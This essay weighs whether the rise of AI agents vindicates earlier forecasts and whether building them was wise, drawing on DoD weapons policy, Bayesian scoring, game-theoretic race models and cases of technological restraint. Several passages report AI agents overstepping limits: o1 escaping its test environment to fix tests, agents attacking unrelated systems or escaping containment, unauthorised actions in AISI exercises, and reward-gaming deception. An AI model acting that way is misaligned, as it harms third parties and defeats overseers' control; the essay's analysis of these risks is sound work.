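One of Gwern's forecasts can be checked against official documents. His essay described the Pentagon as sliding toward fully autonomous drone warfare despite its assurances that a human would stay in the loop. In a 2021 comment, he counted the forecast as a success. He wrote that within years the US Department of Defense had walked back its promise that humans would always authorise actions, and that it now merely wanted principles such as being "equitable" or "traceable". He also mentioned that autonomous drones might have killed people in Libya, but those drones were not American, so their use could not have broken an American pledge.

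The written policy never contained the promise Gwern described. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), issued four years before his essay, required that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve each attack. It also let human-supervised weapons select their own targets, other than people, to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

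Semi-autonomous weapons on drones faced a stricter rule. If such a drone lost contact with its operator, it was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. But three senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside all these limits, once before development and again before use. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary of defence could waive all of that review except the legal part.

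The Department of Defense kept the sentence about human judgement when it amended the directive in 2017. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated comparison that the department kept the sentence again when it replaced the directive in 2023. The new directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes the principles that Gwern mentioned, which the department had adopted in 2020, but they supplement the requirement of human judgement rather than replace it. The new directive also expanded one exemption from the senior review, which now covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects, not people. The Department of Defense quoted an official who called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

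Gwern was therefore wrong about the directive's text. Officials may have promised more in speeches, but scoring the forecast on those would require finding the speeches and their dates. The directive also covers less than a national pledge would. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

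People can read the documents and still disagree about whether the policy has held. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for repeating the 2012 wording without making it clearer. If nobody has defined an "appropriate" level of human judgement, hardly any weapon can be shown to fall below it.

Gwern's forecast about the direction of policy looks much better. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported plans for a command devoted to such warfare. Gwern had also expected operational pressure to turn human overseers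 into rubber stamps. Critics at a Washington hearing in September raised a similar worry, that AI may pick targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Senate draft, by contrast, would strengthen human control by writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, requiring ways for people to intervene in or stop an attack, and forbidding the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The directive's wording may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued in June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year.

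### Forecasts that change what happens

AI developers can read forecasts about themselves and respond to them, which makes these forecasts harder to score than weather forecasts. Suppose researchers warn of a serious accident involving agents within five years, and companies add safeguards that prevent it. The warning then looks false, though it may have been right about what would have happened without the safeguards.

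A forecast can also cause what it predicts. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example from 1948, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A forecast of a race to build agents could do the same if each company hurries because it has read that the others will.

Publishing a forecast can make it inaccurate by changing the chance of the event it predicts. Let p be the published probability that developers will build agents by some date, and let f(p) be the actual chance once they have read it. A forecast that correctly allows for its own effect satisfies p = f(p). If alarming forecasts lead to restraint, f(p) might be 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecaster who publishes 90% then lowers the chance to 45%, but one who publishes 60% is correct, because the actual chance becomes 60%.

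When forecasts encourage the behaviour they predict, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose that companies hold back if the published forecast for agents is below 50%, which makes the actual chance 10%, and race to build them if the forecast is higher, which makes the actual chance 90%. A forecaster could publish either 10% or 90% and be right. Someone who published 90% and saw agents appear would have no grounds for saying that agents were coming regardless of the forecast.

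It is hard to know how much the forecasts influenced the development of agents. Some of the people who discussed them, including Amodei, went on to build the systems, so influence is possible, but customer demand may well have been enough without it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, says that laboratories try to make AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

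Kokotajlo's exception protects a forecaster whose warning leads people to coordinate against agents, but it doesn't address a forecaster who gets credit for predicting agents that the forecast itself encouraged.

### What a correct forecast earns

The people on Twitter who prompted West's question wanted to use Yudkowsky's record on some predictions to decide whether to trust him on others. How much a record like this should count depends on what produced the predictions.

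One common way to grade a forecast is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. For example, one model of the AI industry in 2012 might put the chance that leading companies will rely heavily on agents by 2026 at 90%, and another might put it at 40%.

| Forecast | Score if they do | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
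| 90% | ln 0.9 = −0.105 | ln 0.1 = −2.303 |
| 40% | ln 0.4 = −0.916 | ln 0.6 = −0.511 |

The companies came to rely on agents, so the bolder model scores 0.811 higher. That margin is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.4. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bolder model should rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely should now give the bolder one a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%, which is a fairly modest gain. If the companies had stayed with tools, the odds would have moved by a factor of 6 toward the other model.

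The result supports whatever reasoning produced the 90%. If that reasoning was that customers pay for finished work and companies copy successful rivals, the result supports a theory of what sells, which is compatible with almost any view about danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of serious harm from agents at 35% if the bolder model is right and 25% if the other one is. If they considered the models equally likely before the result, their overall estimate was 30%. After the result, they give the bolder model a 69% chance of being right, so their estimate becomes 0.69 × 35% + 0.31 × 25%, or about 32%.

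The estimate would change more if the same mechanism caused both the adoption and the danger. The page by Yudkowsky and Soares's project proposes such a mechanism, in which training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more "driven" and more like agents, whether or not anyone wants that. The arrival of agents is weaker evidence for this tendency than it would otherwise be, because companies were also building agents on purpose and would have produced them without it.

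Incidents are better evidence here than adoption, because sales figures don't show how agents behave. One of the page's examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

Other claims about danger do not depend on a forecast of adoption. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent. Researchers could test this by comparing the harm agents do at different levels of autonomy, and the comparison would be just as informative if agents had remained a niche product.

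Forecasters can also be right that agents would spread but wrong about how they would behave, for example by expecting them to follow instructions too literally. In the LessWrong comments on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a reader recalled Soares's story about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because more water always makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. ChatGPT mostly handled requests with common sense, which the reader thought should give people "some pause", though the reader still took seriously the risk that AIs will seek power or deceive.

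## Why building something does not show that building it was wise

The spread of agents can look like an answer to the normative claim that nobody should have built them. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Developers built agents.
2. [Bridge premise.]
3. So building agents was wise.

"Wise" here means that building agents was a good choice for people in general, given what the people who made it knew or could have found out. Under Hume's law, the fact that people built agents cannot by itself show that building them was wise. The argument also needs a bridge premise that connects what people did with what was good to do. People who argue this way often leave that premise unstated. The most likely candidates are that the experts chose to build agents, that agents have turned out well, and that agents would have been built anyway.

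### The experts' choice

An appeal to expert judgement needs something like the premise that if the people who know most about a technology weigh its benefits and risks to everyone and decide to build it, building it is probably wise. People often reason this way, for example when they let engineers decide whether a bridge is ready to open. AI developers also have an advantage over outsiders because they can test their models before anyone else sees them.

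But the premise applies only if developers were weighing the benefits and risks to everyone, and the choice to build doesn't show that they were. Suppose a company would gain 100 from building agents, in some unit of value, and people in general would gain 400. There is a 1% chance of a disaster instead, in which people in general would lose 50,000. The company can lose no more than the 1,000 it is worth. Its expected gain is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so it has a good reason to build. The expected gain for people in general is 0.99 × 400 − 0.01 × 50,000 = −104. The company's experts could therefore estimate every number correctly and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else.

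Developers certainly had commercial reasons. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions excitement among investors as well as demand from users. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thought in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Selling people something they want is legitimate, and customers' gains count towards the overall benefit. But customers pay for what an agent does for them, and the price needn't reflect risks to other people.

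Some developers say they did consider everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he went into AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and soon faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lower the overall risk from AI. It would publish safety techniques for others to copy, and its good practices would attract talented people, which would push rivals to match them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic.

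This is a judgement about everyone's benefit, but it compares a world where Anthropic builds AI with one where only other companies do. Someone could accept it and still think a world without agents would be better than either.

Developers also keep building while publicly describing the risk as grave. Amodei did so in September 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet. He concluded that companies must slow down. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some releases and paused some training, but neither is stopping.

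Amodei's position is consistent. He also believes that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These statements are better evidence that building is wise than the fact that Anthropic builds, because he gives reasons that other people can examine. But they support building more slowly than companies have been.

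In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably be holding AI development back quite a lot. A person can evidently work for an AI developer without thinking that the world is handling the technology wisely.

Developers' actions may reveal what they really think. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't believe Anthropic's proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI was "a genuine call to slow down". He thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. If he is right, Anthropic's actions reveal what the company wants, which is weak evidence about what is good for everyone.

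The people who build a technology are also a selected group, because those who think it unwise tend not to build it. Suppose ten teams of experts could each build agents, and each independently has a 20% chance of judging this wise. The chance that at least one team builds them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though a typical team would decide against it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". In reality, all the leading companies built agents, but once one had, competition gave the others a reason to follow whether or not the first had chosen well.

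A survey of experts, including those who don't build AI systems, would be more informative than a list of what companies have built. It would have to include people like Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's models. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio asks whether it is "wise to design AIs that will soon be smarter than us" and could escape human control. He knows companies are building such systems but doesn't treat that as an answer to the question.

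### What agents have done so far

An appeal to results avoids the problem of the experts' motives. It assumes that building a technology was wise if the technology has brought large benefits and no catastrophe. This argument is more promising, but it rests on consequences rather than adoption. The number of hours that agents work measures how much they are used, but to judge whether they have done any good, we need to know whether those hours produced proofs, faulty code or damage.

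The benefits are substantial. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That month, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI in Science* that 637 British and American scientists estimated AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

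The benefit of agents is only what they add to what tools would have brought anyway. The scientists were describing AI in general, which includes chatbots that only answer questions. If tools alone would have saved them five hours a week, agents saved them about two more.

The Navier–Stokes result is harder to imagine without agents. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work. Spending one minute checking each of those hours would take a person about seven working years. People using tools might have proved the same theorem another way, but probably not in four days.

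Agents have also taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, and agents took such action in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. It found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

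The AISI incident was one of several that year. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio hypothesised that such behaviour comes from the way developers train agents. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Trial-and-error training then rewards the models for completing tasks and pleasing raters, so they may learn ways of getting the reward that nobody intended. If this is right, the misbehaviour could become more severe as agents become more capable, unless developers change the training.

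Others think the incidents have less in common. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, whereas AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. He said the incidents did share a lack of monitoring. If so, better monitoring might prevent many of them without changing how developers train agents.

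### How much a safe record proves

Agents have gone three years without causing a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that they are safe. If they carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of three safe years in a row would be 0.999³, or about 99.7%. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance would still be 0.95³, or about 85.7%. Three safe years are therefore only about 1.16 times (0.997/0.857) as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

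Someone who had thought annual catastrophe risks of 5% and 0.1% equally likely should now give the lower risk a probability of about 54%. The record would favour the lower risk by 10 to 1 only after about 46 years without a catastrophe. Yet over 20 years, the chance of a catastrophe is more than half if the annual risk is 5% and about 2% if it is 0.1%.

Even these figures hold only if the risk stays the same. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. It also depends on what agents can do. If the yearly risk were 0.1% for three years and then rose to 20%, the first three years would most likely look the same as the start of a safe future. The agents of 2023 could hardly finish a task, so the fact that they didn't cause a disaster is weak evidence that the agents of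 2027 are safe.

Incidents without serious harm can be more informative than safe years. Suppose incidents like those of 2026 had a 60% chance of happening by now if agents are on a dangerous course, and a 30% chance if they are not. Seeing them should then double the odds of the dangerous course, which more than cancels the 1.16 to 1 from the safe record. These figures are illustrative, and people disagree about the real ones. Anyone who thinks AISI's permissive conditions would have produced such behaviour in harmless agents too will put the two probabilities closer together.

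The good results still matter. If agents keep producing major discoveries, and incidents stay rare and minor as the agents become more capable, the case for having built them will get much stronger. Anyone who still objects will need to explain what that record leaves out.

### Judging a decision by what people knew

Even good results would not be enough to make the decision wise. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $200. The average loss is $11 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11). If 100 people take the bet, about 90 of them will win and can point to their winnings, but they were lucky, and it would be unwise for any of them to take the bet again.

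People find it hard to ignore luck when judging decisions. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked volunteers to rate descriptions of medical decisions. Volunteers tended to rate the same decision more highly when the patient recovered than when the patient died, even though the doctor knew the same things in both cases.

It makes sense to judge a decision on what was known at the time because people choose their actions without being certain of the outcomes. They can only learn to choose better by looking at how they used the information they had. The judgement should also take into account information they could easily have obtained. A company that skips a cheap safety test can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the test would have found.

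Amodei thinks the AI pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then", because the models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. Safety researchers would have had little to study, so in his view they would have gained little from the extra time. By 2026 the models provided plenty of evidence of how AI goes wrong, and he considers an extra year or two very valuable.

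If he is right about what researchers could have learned, this is a good reason not to have paused for the sake of research. But he also writes that more time would allow public deliberation about how to use the technology, and people could have started that in 2023. Governments could also have prepared rules before companies depended on agents. Carlsmith calls one version of this "building the brakes", which means making it possible to slow down later if the evidence calls for it, and it doesn't require a finished agent to experiment on. Gwern had already published the main reasons for expecting agents in 2016.

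Waiting for evidence can do harm too. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the medical ethicist Boy Vijlbrief describes the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can steer it but know too little to steer it well. By the time they understand it, so many people may rely on it that changing course is impractical. Vijlbrief thinks there should be a point in between when people know enough and can still act.

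Companies made several decisions about agents, and each should be judged separately. They gave language models tools in 2023, later trained models heavily for long tasks, and continued after the incidents of 2026. Releasing the clumsy agents of 2023 may have been reasonable even if continuing at full speed in 2026 is not. Good results from the early agents do not excuse a bad decision about the later ones.

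### Whether there was anything to decide

According to the argument from inevitability, agents would have been built whatever anyone did, so nobody can have been unwise to build them. If sound, this argument would make it unnecessary to judge whether building them was wise. It relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Even if agents were inevitable, that wouldn't make building them wise. A solar eclipse is inevitable, but it is neither wise nor unwise because nobody decides to have one. Inevitability would at most excuse people for the existence of agents, not for their own part in building them, because a company that couldn't prevent agents from being built could still have declined to build them.

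The word "can" is also ambiguous between what one company can do alone and what all of them can do together. A single fishing boat that stays in port can't save a declining stock of fish, but the whole fleet can. Similarly, "agents would have come anyway" might be true if only one company had held back, but false if all of them had.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a single developer to hold back. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety, but only until they catch up. A developer can also drop out of the race and fall behind, for instance because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will. The companies still in the race would still pose a risk, although the developer that left could keep publishing safety research.

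Anthropic's conduct in 2026 illustrates how little one company can achieve alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped a pledge to stop training if it couldn't be certain that a model was safe, and an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November the company did postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

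Several developers acting together could do far more, but many people assume they never would, usually because they think the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the race need not be like this. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligent AI. Country A believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds it first, 60% if country B does, and 10% if both go slowly.

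To finish the calculation, let a surviving world be worth 100 to A if A leads it, 60 if B leads it and 80 if they share power, and let extinction be worth 0. If both rush, suppose that each is equally likely to get there first. A's expected values are then:

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| A rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | ½ × 50 + ½ × 24 = 37 |

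A does better by doing whatever B does, including holding back when B holds back, because the extra risk of extinction from rushing then outweighs the value of leadership. If B has the same preferences, both countries rushing and both holding back are stable outcomes. Which one comes about depends largely on what each country expects of the other, so a government that insists a race is inevitable can help to cause one.

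Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real situation is this favourable. A government that believed there was no risk of extinction would rush whatever its rival did, since if the rival held back, it would expect 100 from rushing and only 80 from holding back too. In that case, the obstacle to restraint would be a belief about the risk, which evidence could change.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims that need separate reasons. His argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first is a reason against stopping unilaterally, but a much weaker one against a pause that those states would join and others could verify. The AI Futures Project would test feasibility by pausing as soon as possible, negotiating hard for an international agreement, and resuming only if China is determined to race regardless. If that negotiation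 failed, it would be evidence that a joint pause was infeasible, at least at that time. No government has made a comparable attempt, so the existence of agents does not show that a joint pause was infeasible.

### Technologies that people have held back

A broader version of the inevitability argument is that people always build any technology that is valuable enough. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls such arguments about AI misleading, and the article treats them as the latest form of an old belief that technology follows its own course. The broader version is easier to test because history contains many valuable technologies.

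Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that people slowed or stopped because of worries about safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines, although the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace argues that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than many believe, but she doesn't claim that all this caution was wise.

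Heritable genome editing is one of the clearest cases. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way the resulting child can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant policies. Of those, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it.

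In the United States, the restraint depends on a provision of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for roughly a decade. It stops the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos. Scientific bodies also support holding back. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated a call by three gene-therapy organisations for a ten-year moratorium, and Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued for the same period. The restraint has lasted even though one scientist broke it, editing tools have improved for several years, and no world government or single global treaty enforces it.

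One objection is that restraint was easier with genome editing because it never offered anything like the profits of AI agents. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and Undark cites an analysis of 19 disorders that put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year.

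Events since 2025 fit this objection. Several start-ups have appeared, and entrepreneurs have begun to present gene editing as a way to have taller or cleverer children, which would be a much larger market if it worked. Some start-ups have discussed working in countries with looser rules. In September, Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that one of them, Origin Genomics, wants to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. If the bans fall as soon as serious money can be made, they will be poor evidence that people could have held back AI agents.

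Geoengineering looks like a better answer to the objection. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at between one and ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century, and nobody has deployed it on a large scale. But most of that value would come from a cooler climate, which benefits everyone and is hard for a company to sell. An agent earns money for its owner straight away. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* drew a similar contrast between AI and nuclear power, arguing that developers can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to support strict rules.

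No historical case of restraint matches agents in how large the rewards are, how quickly they arrive and how easily private companies can collect them. But advanced AI depends on huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage. A laboratory can edit an embryo with much less equipment. The historical cases therefore refute the claim that people always build valuable technologies, but they don't show that people could have prevented agents.

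They also suggest that anyone who calls capable agents inevitable should say by when. Even if somebody would have built them by 2050 under any plausible policy, it doesn't follow that companies had to deploy them by 2026. A delay of several years could have given people time to learn how to control them.

### From "they will build it anyway" to "we should speed it up"

Some people use the inevitability of agents to argue for more than accepting them. When language models could plan and forecast fairly well but rarely acted alone, one online forum user worried that agents were the dangerous kind of AI. The user considered restricting agents and promoting tools, but rejected this because researchers love making things and would build agents anyway. Instead, the user suggested speeding up research on agents as much as possible and slowing down work on tools that plan.

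The argument for building agents early was based on the risk of a "planning overhang". An agent that arrived late could use excellent planning tools from its first day and might become powerful very suddenly. If weak agents arrived early, people could get used to them and learn from their mistakes while the stakes were still low.

The argument that others will build AI agents anyway supports speeding up only if agents are also safer when they come sooner. That would be a real reason to speed up, but it could be false. Faster research on agents would leave less time to learn how to control them, and it might also produce better planners along the way.

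The argument is also inconsistent about whether people can affect when agents arrive. If nobody can, a campaign to hurry them is pointless. If a campaign can bring them forward by two years, another might be able to delay them by as much. The proposal to slow down planning tools has the same problem, since researchers love making those too and companies can sell them.

The belief that others will build agents can support more modest conclusions. A government can prepare for accidents, and a researcher can study how to make agents safe without making them more capable. A company may decide to build agents because it expects to be more careful than its rivals, which is roughly Amodei's reasoning. Each of these decisions needs its own evidence, such as, in the company's case, a record of being more careful. A company that gives its rivals' plans as its only reason has not yet explained why another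 developer would help.

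## What competition does to adoption as evidence

The best case for adoption as evidence is that customers choose agents freely and learn from using them. A company that pays for an agent expects to gain more from it than the price, and after a few months it knows what the agent has done, so it can renew the contract based on experience. It could also have gone elsewhere, because several developers sell agents and people can still buy plain chatbots. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. That choice makes sales informative, since a monopolist can keep selling a poor product to people who have no alternative.

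Customers are paying a lot. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Agents bring in only part of that, since the figure covers everything the company sells, including chatbots. The laboratories' own staff also give agents several hours of work for every hour they work themselves, and they would probably notice if most of the agents' work were useless.

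It is reasonable to conclude that agents are useful to the people who buy them, and competition strengthens that conclusion. But competition makes developers' decision to build agents much weaker evidence that building them was wise.

Customers may also buy agents to avoid losing business to competitors. Suppose two law firms each pay $1 million a year for agents that help them win clients from each other. If only one firm had agents, it would take $3 million of business from the other. Since both have them, neither gains any business, and each is $1 million worse off than if agents did not exist. Each will still renew, because cancelling would save it $1 million but cost it $3 million. Most agents produce something besides an advantage over a rival, such as working code, but renewals alone don't show how much.

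### What prices leave out

A price depends on what the buyer gains and what the seller spends. Effects on anyone else, which economists call externalities, change the price only if a court, a regulator or an insurer makes the buyer or seller pay for them.

An agent might be worth $300 a month to its user, cost the developer $120 a month to run and sell for $200. The user would gain $100 and the developer $80. If the agent also had a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of doing $2 million of damage to strangers, for example by breaking into their computers, the expected damage would be $200 a month. People as a whole would lose $20 a month, but the user and the developer would both still gain, so the user would keep renewing. If the chance of damage were 1 in a million, the expected damage would be $2 a month and people as a whole would gain $178, but the sales figures would be the same.

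Sales can understate the value of agents as easily as they overstate it, because prices also leave out benefits. Mathematicians can build on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution without paying for it, and a medicine that agents help discover may be worth far more to patients than the developer earns from it.

Liability law makes companies pay for some of the harm that their prices leave out. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think this would be enough to ensure safety. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a mostly critical commentary. One difficulty is that a company can't lose more than it is worth, so even a perfect court couldn't make its owners take into account the full cost of a much larger disaster.

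### A game that ends with two agents

The value of each developer's choice depends on what the other chooses, and this can lead both to an outcome that neither wanted. Suppose developers A and B each choose between building tools and building agents. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B builds tools | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| A builds tools | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
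| A builds agents | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B builds tools, A gets 3 by building tools and 4 by building agents. If B builds agents, A gets 1 by building tools and 2 by building agents. A does better with agents in both cases, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore build agents and get 2, although each would get 3 if both built tools.

If the payoff when both developers build agents were 5 each instead of 2, building agents would still be the better choice whatever the other developer did. Both would still build them, but this would now also be the outcome they both like best. Someone who knows only that both developers built agents therefore can't tell which of the two games they were playing.

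People inside the companies think the pressure is real. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They were writing about the automation of AI research, not the choice between tools and agents, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace it. They may also prefer to think that rivals leave their employers no choice. But if they are right, the fact that these companies keep going is weak evidence of how fast their staff think AI should advance.

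Other writers dispute the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of those who favour racing, and argues that they underrate the risks of a race and may overrate the prize. Racing also makes the opponent more likely to race. In the table, this could lower the payoff for building agents alone from 4 to 2.5. Each developer would then do best to build tools as long as the other did, much as in Carlsmith's example of two countries.

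Even with the original payoffs, both developers might stay with tools if they faced the choice every year. Suppose each builds tools until the other builds agents, and builds agents from then on. The first developer to build agents gains 1 that year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If a payoff next year is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is more than the gain of 1 if δ is greater than ½. This strategy works only if each developer can see what the other is building and a year's head start with agents doesn't decide the contest.

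### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of a contest that one team wins outright comes from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model and restates it as a game in which each of n competitors chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. This level determines how likely the competitor is to avoid a disaster if it wins.

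Each team also has a capability c, which lies between 0 and some maximum μ. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by giving up safety. If the winner avoids a disaster, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing to that winner. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. The leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can either accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average, or overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore Δ/e. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and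 the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 40%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer in capability. They also found, to their surprise, that information increases it. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. The table gives the average risk of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ.

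| | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 4 | 20% | 45% |

A team that abandons all safety can make up for any difference in skill when μ is 1, but for only a quarter of the possible range when μ is 4, so teams have less to gain from taking risks. Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know where it stands improves its chances only slightly by making a small cut in safety. A team that knows it is just behind can win outright with the same cut, and the leader has to cut its own safety to prevent that.

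Each team in the model makes the best choice it can given what the others do, and none is careless or misinformed. Together they may still accept a two-in-three chance of disaster. Gwern predicted that competition would make developers stop asking people to approve each step, and a developer that does so may likewise be reacting to how close its rivals are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that position in the race affects how much risk competitors take.

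*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises some newer models. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, which agrees with the older result. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict what Armstrong and his colleagues found about information, but the teams in their model choose only once, whereas companies trying to hold back together for years presumably need to check on each other.

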